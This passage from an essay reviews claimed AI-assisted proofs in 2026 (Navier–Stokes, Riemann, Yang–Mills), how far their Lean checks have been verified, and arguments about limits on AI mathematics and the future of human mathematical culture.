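The other two results concern fluids. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations include friction. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University found a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force pushing the fluid. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that the pair had published proofs in Lean. OpenAI followed on 8 September with a paper and a Lean proof for Navier–Stokes, also with an outside force (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize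 Problem*, 2026).

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The institute states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that amount to a disproof. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped to improve its models. It acknowledges that the pair were first with the Euler equations.

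### How far people have checked them

Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written at its top. Someone still has to check that this statement is the actual problem and that the accompanying paper contains the same proof. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge published a study showing that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

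OpenAI released a large set of manuscripts on the same day. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 of them, or roughly 9 per cent. Not all of the manuscripts give full solutions.

The most striking manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero, apart from some well-understood ones, has real part 1/2. The manuscript proves that none has real part above 7/8. Others have rerun its Lean proof, and the statement being proved is only nine lines long, so it is easy to inspect. A second manuscript shows that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new manuscripts that nobody had confirmed when Leech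 and colleagues wrote.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One, the first half of another Clay problem, establishes that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists chosen by OpenAI compared the statement in the Lean code with the problem and accepted it on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, OpenAI had still not released the 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists "do not claim to fully understand". The other two results are a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions and a disproof of a standard assumption about how slow certain algorithms must be. OpenAI released the model's output on both for experts to study.

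The largest claims came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, and he and Buckmaster posted a paper on Navier–Stokes without an outside force, the case that many mathematicians regard as the central question. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* cites a Bloomberg report that Andrew Sutherland of MIT and at least three other mathematicians had successfully run the Lean check of the Riemann proof. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct.

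Reports differ on how much this check established. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists had certified the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) says that nobody outside the team had yet said that the Lean statement expressed the real Riemann hypothesis. Both can be true if "certified" means only that the code ran without errors. The new Navier–Stokes proof had less support because it depends on a numerical certificate that its authors had not released. In late November, neither result had official recognition.

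Several of these claims may still be wrong. But the companies had clearly not given up on mathematics by the end of November, and the Yang–Mills and Riemann results would be remarkable even if all the others were wrong.

### The case for a slowdown

Lists of problems that AI cannot solve have quickly become outdated. In 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes called the Clay problems "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint. Shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, The Decoder still described the six unsolved ones as out of reach for AI. A better argument for limits has to explain why some kinds of problem should stay difficult for AI.

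Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, suggests such an explanation. The new proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes "ten Balabans" would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The second half of the problem, called the mass gap, is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no similar starting point for it and guesses a solution is "pretty far off".

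If this is typical, AI is very good at completing work that people left unfinished, and such work may become scarce. The success with Schwartz's problem fits this explanation. Trefor Bazett, a mathematician whom The Decoder cites, also finds that AI does much better in some fields, such as graph theory, than in others.

Cost could also slow progress. In October ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, about fifty times as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, and solved two more problems. The scaling laws also predict that each further reduction in a model's loss requires a much larger increase in computation. A company might pay millions to solve a famous prize problem but not to prove an ordinary lemma.

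Other doubts concern the purpose of the work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) that his own proofs belong to a wider programme, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas". Lauren Williams of First Proof, like Williamson, stresses the importance of choosing good questions. These points are serious, but they describe what models lacked in June 2026, and neither is a reason why later models could not acquire it.

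I find the argument about unfinished work the most convincing, and the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of it. Before Alpöge's announcement, the number theorist Frank Calegari called the bound of 7/8 an intermediate result that nobody imagined anyone would prove "without also getting RH". If Alpöge's proof is right, getting from that bound to the full hypothesis took about six weeks. It would then matter how much of the proof came from existing techniques, and Alpöge admits he does not yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out.

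### Whether human mathematics will flourish

Williamson supports his belief that human mathematics "will survive and flourish" with a quotation from William Thurston instead of evidence. Thurston wrote that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians" who spread understanding and give life to old and new ideas. Williamson similarly describes mathematics as a conversation that has lasted for millennia, with long silences while people absorb what others have said.

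Daniel Litt defends a similar view by imagining a library that contains every possible proof. He thinks mathematicians would be delighted and would start reading. He told Howlett that "the job now is to try to understand things", so his own work would not change. Kirwin Hampshire, quoted in The Decoder, uses the same library to argue the opposite. For him, creating new mathematics is close to a spiritual experience, and he calls it a nightmare to go on writing when every masterpiece already exists.

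Thurston's sentence explains why a mathematician would want the community to continue, but not who would pay for it or why students would join. Timothy Gowers fears the "possible destruction of mathematical culture". If fewer people spend years becoming experts, the literature could grow enormously within a decade or two, with no community left that really understands it. Williamson calls for rewarding understanding in response to this danger, and his optimism probably depends on whether universities do so.
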